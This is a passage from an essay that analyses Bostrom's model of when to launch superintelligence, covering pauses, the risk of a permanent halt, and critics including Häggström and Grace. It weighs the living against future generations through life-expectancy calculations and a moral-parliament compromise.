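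| Length of delay | Fall needed | Fall at 10% yearly progress | Fall at 1% yearly progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Six weeks | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| 60 to 90 days | 0.12 to 0.19 | 0.34 to 0.51 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| One to two years | 0.76 to 1.5 | 2.0 to 3.8 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Over such short periods, the benefit and the loss both grow in proportion to the delay, so either all of these delays are worthwhile or none is. At a 20% risk, they are worthwhile for people alive today if safety work removes more than about 4% of the risk each year.

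If progress is that good, the best delays in the models are much longer than the head of any leading company has proposed. If the 40% risk that Thomas gives were entirely a risk of death, then with 10% yearly progress the best delay for people now alive in the basic model would be about seven years at Bostrom's death rate and about 18 at the actual one. Even in the invented two-phase example, the pause after the system is ready lasts 15 months at Bostrom's rate and nearly six years at the actual rate.

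No company could pause for that long alone. According to Amodei, the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese companies seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The leading company can use its lead to pause for safety work. Bostrom considers this one of the less dangerous kinds of pause because it ends when a competitor catches up. A longer delay requires rivals to stop too, under national law or an international agreement.

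Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes instead to block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of capability unless safety has improved to match. This is closer to Bostrom's testing policy than to a fixed delay, since the length of the wait would depend on the evidence.

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. The value of such a limit to people alive today would depend on whether a system below it could still cure the diseases that make waiting so harmful.

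There may also be little time to choose. Mowshowitz quotes Paul Christiano, who sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". If Christiano is right, Phase 1 is almost over, and a pause would have to start almost immediately or come after the system existed.

### How a pause could make AI more dangerous

A pause can make the eventual launch more dangerous if development continues out of sight. Bostrom warns that a pause could move work to secret projects, to less scrupulous developers or to countries that refuse to cooperate. An exemption for national security could shift it to the armed forces, which might put more effort into weapons and less into alignment. An international agreement would prevent some of these shifts, but its members might cheat or accuse one another of cheating, and a regime strong enough to catch them could become oppressive.

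Hardware and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause in large training runs. When the pause ended, developers could use all these improvements at once, and AI might advance faster than it would have without the pause. People would have had no chance to get used to the systems in between.

Other failures are political. If a pause comes too early and nothing bad happens, people may refuse a later one that would have helped more. Badly designed rules can add paperwork without improving safety. The campaign for a pause could turn AI into a partisan issue, push some supporters towards violence, or unite the companies against safety researchers. Bostrom also allows that a failed campaign might do some good, for instance by persuading governments to fund safety work as a milder alternative.

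These dangers count more against particular kinds of pause than against delay itself. If work would continue elsewhere, a national ban might not delay the launch at all. People who warn that a global ban would be oppressive are assuming that it would work. The two objections can't both apply in full to the same policy, but a badly enforced ban could have some of both problems, with heavy surveillance at home and a secret project abroad.

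In the models, such failures lower r and can make it negative. If a year's pause moved AI to developers whose launch carried a 25% risk instead of 20%, it would harm the living, near generations and remote generations, so no weighting of these groups would justify it.

### A pause that never ends

Another worry is that a pause succeeds and becomes permanent. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress has depended on rapidly growing investment. If a pause broke that momentum, investors would be scared off and hard to win back, leaving only gradual improvements in computer chips to drive progress. Wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

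In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks a very long halt is unlikely. She compares people who fear one to a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out, in case he can never get warm again. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations will have every reason to want it. She suspects those who doubt this treat people today as far more capable of making decisions than people in the future.

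The investment argument supports a long delay better than a permanent halt. Suppose spending on the largest training runs fell a hundredfold while the price of computing kept halving every two years. Today's largest runs would be affordable again in about 13 years. A permanent halt would also require stopping chips from improving or keeping people from using them.

A law could delay AI indefinitely. Many countries have banned human cloning with no end date, and few people expect them to lift those bans. Bostrom describes how a temporary ban could also last indefinitely without anyone intending it. A swimmer may keep putting off getting into cold water for another minute, because the shock always looks worse when it is about to happen. A government could likewise postpone the launch of AI every year, deciding that the next year would be better.

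But cloning offers most people little, whereas AI might cure a voter's cancer. Rival governments would also have military and economic reasons to restart. Grace's view seems more plausible for a pause that depends on repeated agreement between competing countries. A single world authority that could enforce a ban and had no rivals would be much more likely to keep it.

We can calculate how likely a permanent halt would have to be to make a pause a mistake. We assume a planned ten-year pause with 10% yearly progress, today's death rate for the living and a 0.1% background hazard for humanity. We also assume that if the halt becomes permanent, the living get only their ordinary 40 years and humanity loses its long future.

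| Risk of launching today | Chance of permanence that cancels the benefit, for the living | The same, for remote generations |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8% | 13% |
| 50% | 37% | 39% |

Someone who puts the launch risk at 50% can therefore support the pause even if it has a one in three chance of never ending. If the launch risk is 20%, a one in ten chance of a permanent pause is too high for people alive today but not for remote generations. The figures for remote generations are also cautious, because people might flourish for a very long time without superintelligence. If a permanent pause lost only half the value of the future, the highest chance of one that remote generations could accept at a 20% launch risk would rise from 13% to 29%.

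The weightings give much more different results for a fifty-year halt. That is longer than the 40 years the average person now alive has left. Most people over 30 would die before the halt ended, so for them it would be little different from a permanent ban. Most of today's children would live to see the launch, but in their fifties and sixties.

Near generations as a whole would lose much less. If a fifty-year halt began today, a grandchild born in 2060 would be only 16 when it ended, and could still expect most of whatever benefits AI brought. A permanent ban would deny those benefits to her and her children.

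A fifty-year delay hardly matters for remote generations. Every day of waiting puts more galaxies out of reach for ever, an objection that Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, says in *Holly Elmore's Shortform* that she has heard. But by Bostrom's reasoning in 2003, that loss is tiny compared with even a small change in extinction risk. On the figures that made 38 years the best wait for humanity, waiting 50 years instead lowers humanity's chance of a long future by only about half a percentage point.

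Grace also claims that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. Someone who cares mainly about remote generations can accept that, provided the rules don't stop AI permanently. But the claim is too strong for someone who counts only people alive today. If AI would prevent most deaths, a decade of unnecessary delay would let hundreds of millions of people die. An immediate launch with a several per cent risk of killing everyone would kill as many in expectation.

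## Whether counting only the living is a sound guide

Readers argued at length about whose lives should count after Bostrom posted his paper online, and he answered several of them.

### Killing most people for the sake of a few

One objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom lets the risk of catastrophe stand for the share of people a launch would kill. Read that way, his simplest model favours even a launch that is certain to kill nearly 97% of people, which most people would find monstrous. A reader added that such a launch would at least leave about 246 million survivors, who could have children and rebuild, whereas a launch with a 97% risk of killing everyone would probably leave nobody. Anyone who rejects the first launch and cares even slightly about later generations should therefore think the second is worse.

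Bostrom replied that he meant the simple model to show only when a launch raises life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. His later models include some of what the simple one leaves out, and he warns in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

This answers the point about 97%, but the timing models also end in a launch that might kill everyone. The same reader calculated that with a 50% risk today and 5% yearly safety progress, people should launch when the risk is still 32%. At the actual death rate, they should wait until it is about 12%, which still means more than 750 million expected deaths among people now alive. Adding risk aversion doesn't distinguish the two bargains either, because if a lottery decides who dies, each person has the same 12% chance of death whether the launch might kill everyone or is certain to kill about one person in nine.

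Bostrom gave two reasons for treating a lottery that kills a random part of the population differently from the gamble of letting technology advance. First, killing people may be wrong in a way that letting technology advance is not, even if the numbers match. Second, the lottery leaves some people dead and others with centuries to live, whereas everyone shares the same fate in the gamble. This matters to anyone who objects to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

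The distinction between killing and letting die may weaken the case for speed overall, because a failed launch kills people, whereas a delay lets them die of disease. If each death in a failed launch counted ten times as much as a death from disease, a year's delay would break even if it cut the risk of a failed launch by 0.076 percentage points instead of 0.76. Some defenders of speed reply that a government that forbids a cure is like a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating. But a launch endangers everyone, while the surgeon endangers only a patient who agreed to the operation, so a government that stops a launch is protecting people as well as depriving them.

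Longtermists who add up lives face a similar problem. Suppose 1.3 trillion people would be born over the next ten thousand years. A total utilitarian should then accept the deaths of 97% of people now alive if this cut the risk of extinction by a little over 0.6 percentage points, provided the survivors could rebuild. The monstrous bargain therefore counts mainly against adding up welfare without limits on what one may do to people, whichever generations one counts.

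A more specific objection to the strict view is based on what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned the same way. Imagine that in 1500 alchemists offered everyone alive a one in a thousand chance of an elixir that would let them live 1,400 years, at some risk of wiping out humanity. If neither happened, people would live their usual 40 years. If only the living counted, they should have accepted any risk of extinction up to 3.4%. If generation after generation had accepted gambles that risky, humanity would have been 34 times as likely to die out as to find the elixir.

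Bostrom could answer that no earlier generation had a realistic chance of such long lives, while superintelligence might provide one. That explains why the strict view would have done little harm in the past, but not why people in 1500 would have been entitled to risk the existence of everyone born since.

### What else the living want

Another reader objected that quality-adjusted life-years leave out things ordinary people want, such as happy children, a world that doesn't end, or even a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. But he repeated that concern for family gives people reasons both for and against slowing AI, and he thought the wish for the world not to end belonged in a different analysis.

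The wish for humanity to last for ever also belongs to living people, so a view that counts only them can include it, just as it can include a grandmother's hope for her family. Her hope gives weight to near generations and the wider wish gives weight to remote ones, though probably few people would give up much for the sake of humanity in the year 50,000.

Even a strong wish for humanity to survive may count for little against 1,400 years of life. Suppose a man would give up 20 of his remaining 40 years to make sure that humanity outlives him. That is half of the life he has left, but less than 2% of 1,400 years. In the timing model, with the actual death rate and 10% yearly progress, a wish of that strength lowers the launch threshold only from 6.1% to 6.0%. If he would give up half of whatever life he could have, however long, the threshold falls to 4.2%. At the same rate of progress,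 someone who cared only about humanity's survival would want it below 1%. The wishes of the living can therefore give near generations some weight, but they give distant generations much less than longtermists want, unless people care more about humanity's survival than about their own.

In an earlier forum debate, three participants guessed how far the risk must fall for ordinary people or governments to accept a year's delay. One said about 0.1 percentage points, because most people mind a death after a long and healthy life much less than the death of a child, and want their families to carry on for at least several generations. An opponent who favoured speed thought the common-sense figure was closer to one point. A third thought governments would insist on about 0.01 points. If the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth of its remaining level each year, these thresholds imply waits of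 about 29, 7 and 51 years respectively. None offered survey evidence.

Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, learned at 20 that she carried a mutation that put her at very high risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers, and she dreamed of using AI to detect the disease. In June 2026 she published *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in The Atlantic. According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), she expects AI to help cancer research but not to cure cancer soon enough to outweigh the dangers of rushing. Clinical trials, limited biological data and ethical limits on experiments slow medicine in ways that don't apply to chess or coding.

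Much of this argument is about facts, so someone who counts only the living could accept it. The woman with the mutation may not be sacrificing anything by her preference. If the mutation gave her a 1% chance of dying each year, about five times that of an average American of 40, her launch threshold would be about 8%. If the risk today were 20%, waiting between eight and nine years would be best for her. Someone already dying of cancer might well prefer to launch without waiting.

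### Häggström's criticism

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI. He counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced his views on AI. The paper shocked him because Bostrom was known for his warnings about extinction and hasn't withdrawn them.

Häggström calls Bostrom's decision to leave the impersonal analysis for later "a kind of deniability clause". Bostrom can tell anyone upset by the results that they are only calculations and not his recommendations. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he postpones to a future that may never come.

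A note at the top of the online copy gives this complaint some support. In it, Bostrom explains that he had planned to cover the impersonal view too, but set it aside to keep the paper from growing even longer, and that the later work "might never get done". He also stresses that the paper leaves out other important factors people would need to consider before deciding which timeline is best overall.

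Bostrom argues in his defence that philosophers often work out what follows from a position without endorsing it. He did the same for the impersonal view in 2003, and he considers that view even further from how governments make decisions. The defence is reasonable, especially since many people argue for faster AI on behalf of the living. But the paper doesn't always make its conclusions conditional. At the end, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without adding that this depends on whose lives count.

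Häggström says the paper sometimes recommends launching immediately at a 95% risk, which makes it sound more reckless than it is. In the basic model, this happens only if safety work achieves nothing. With even 1% yearly progress, the best wait is 31 years. At a 50% risk and 10% yearly progress, a 60-year-old American, close in age to Häggström, who is 58, should want to wait 11 years for his own sake alone. Counting only the living favors launching as fast as possible only if the risk is already low or safety progress is very slow.

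Häggström's point about preferences is stronger. He expects that most ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. A defender of Bostrom's analysis might say that they are confused about what they really want. Häggström calls acting on that belief paternalism, and he rejects it when the result may be everyone's death. He has no survey to support his guess, and people's answers would probably depend on the question's wording and on how ill they were.

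Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and even Häggström thinks that may be too much. But he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

A vote on when to launch might favour a long wait even if people thought only of themselves. With a 50% risk and 10% progress, an American of 40 would do best to wait 19 years. If the middle voter had the same interests as that 40-year-old, and everyone preferred dates closer to their own best one, a launch in 19 years would beat any other date. Children, who have the most reason to wait, presumably couldn't vote, and neither could the unborn.

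Häggström most fears that powerful people will treat the paper as a guide to policy. He worries in particular that it will encourage Amodei, whom he sees as strongly motivated to race ahead. Amodei's call in September for an extra year or two doesn't fit that fear well.

### Whom governments and voters favour

Bostrom also argues that the strict view is closer to ordinary politics than the impersonal one. Governments mostly try to benefit their present citizens, and they spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for the living. They may even take more from later generations than they give them, by borrowing to pay for today's consumption. Other defenders of rapid AI development add that countries save little, that birth rates have fallen sharply, and that societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction.

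Critics reply that governments plan climate policy decades ahead and expect nuclear waste to stay contained for centuries. One critic suggested asking politicians about a world in which everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died, and was confident that nearly all of them would call it a catastrophe. He thought governments neglect the distant future mainly because they can't predict it. He considered extinction an exception because it would clearly leave a country with no future.

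Much of this evidence is weaker than either side suggests. A couple who choose to have one child instead of three may still be horrified by the idea of a world without children. Governments that borrow may expect their citizens' grandchildren to be richer. Nuclear-waste rules mostly protect people who will exist anyway. These rules count against the strict view, which would ignore a leak in 2300, but someone could support them and still believe that extinction deprives unborn people of nothing. The infertility example tests that belief directly, though so far it is only a guess about what politicians would say.

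Spending on medicine is hard to interpret too. Societies spend little on research into ageing itself, and many people neglect simple ways to live longer, which suggests that they don't much mind dying old. But campaigns against smoking, air pollution and obesity also prevent some of the damage that builds up with age. If a treatment for ageing worked, many people would probably pay a lot for it.

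Even if governments do act mainly for the living, that doesn't show they are right to. Bostrom himself points out that voters care relatively little about people in other countries. If that doesn't justify ignoring foreigners, then neglect of the unborn doesn't justify ignoring the unborn. Anyone who thinks it does justify ignoring foreigners must also reject the strict view, which counts foreigners as much as compatriots. Evidence about behaviour is more relevant to whether the public would consent to a launch, though asking people would be better.

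### Extra weight for people who already exist

A hybrid view combines the two positions, much as the weight K did for unborn grandchildren. It holds that people have strong reasons to help those who already exist and weaker reasons to create additional good lives. Unlike the strict view, it doesn't permit the present generation to sterilise itself and use up the planet's resources just because it would enjoy life more that way.

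Giving future lives some value doesn't create a duty to have children. A kidney patient's life is valuable, but nobody is obliged to give up a kidney to save it. A woman's right to decide whether to become pregnant is surely at least as strong as the right to keep a kidney.

The hybrid view can lead to a moderate delay. Suppose, for example, that the risk from AI today is 20%, that safety work cuts it by 10% a year, and that humanity also faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes. The best wait is then about 11 years if only the living count and 29 years if only humanity's survival counts.

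Someone who gives each of the 13 billion people born over the next century a tenth of a living person's weight should wait about 12 and a half years. If she instead considers the next ten thousand years and gives each of 1.3 trillion future people a hundredth of a living person's weight, she should wait 18 to 19 years. Both figures assume that future people would live as long as those who survive a successful launch.

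The compromise fails if the future is large enough. Bostrom's 2003 estimate allowed for 10²³ people alive at once. If each counted for a millionth as much as a living person, they would still outweigh everyone now alive more than ten million times over, and the best wait would again be about 29 years. A hybrid view therefore needs a further limit to give a moderate answer, such as a cap on the total value future lives can add. Without an independent reason for the cap, it looks chosen to produce the desired answer.

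People may also disagree about how much less creating a new life matters. Given the choice between doubling one happy person's happiness and creating a second person who is just as happy, some would create the second person.

### A moral parliament

Someone unsure which moral view is right could instead imagine a parliament in which delegates for each view bargain over what to do. The more likely she thinks a view is to be true, the more seats it gets, so a larger future doesn't give longtermists more seats.

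The table uses the same assumptions as the hybrid example. The 0.1% yearly extinction risk applies only to the last column.

| Launch date | Expected years for a person now alive | Humanity's chance of a long future |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,120 | 80% |
| In 11 years | 1,217 | 93% |
| In 14 years | 1,214 | 94% |
| In 20 years | 1,192 | 96% |
| In 29 years | 1,138 | 96% |

The two groups of delegates want dates 18 years apart, but each can give up several years and lose little. Waiting 14 years instead of 11 reduces the living's expected years by only about three, out of more than 1,200, and raises humanity's chance by about 1.4 percentage points. Launching in 20 years instead of 29 lowers that chance by only 0.6 points and gives the living another 53 expected years each.

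Suppose the two groups have equal numbers of seats, and the launch happens immediately if they can't agree. A standard bargaining rule picks the launch date that maximises the product of their gains over an immediate launch. That date is about 14 years from now. If the rule weights each group's gains by its seats, the wait is about 12 years when the living have nine tenths of the seats and about 21 years when they have one tenth.

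The result also depends on what happens if the delegates fail to agree. With equal numbers of seats, the compromise moves to about 16 years if failing to agree means never launching. This assumes that, without a launch, the living would get their ordinary 40 years and humanity would lose its long future.

Delegates could bargain over more than the launch date. Those who represent the living might accept a few more years' delay in return for medical research with narrower AI, which could save people in the meantime. Longtermists might accept an earlier launch in return for more spending on safety research.

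Using a moral parliament still requires deciding how many seats each view deserves. Some critics of Bostrom's paper would give hardly any to the view that only the living count, because it treats human extinction as no loss beyond their deaths. One defender refuses to take seriously any view on which vast numbers of possible people make those now alive count for almost nothing.
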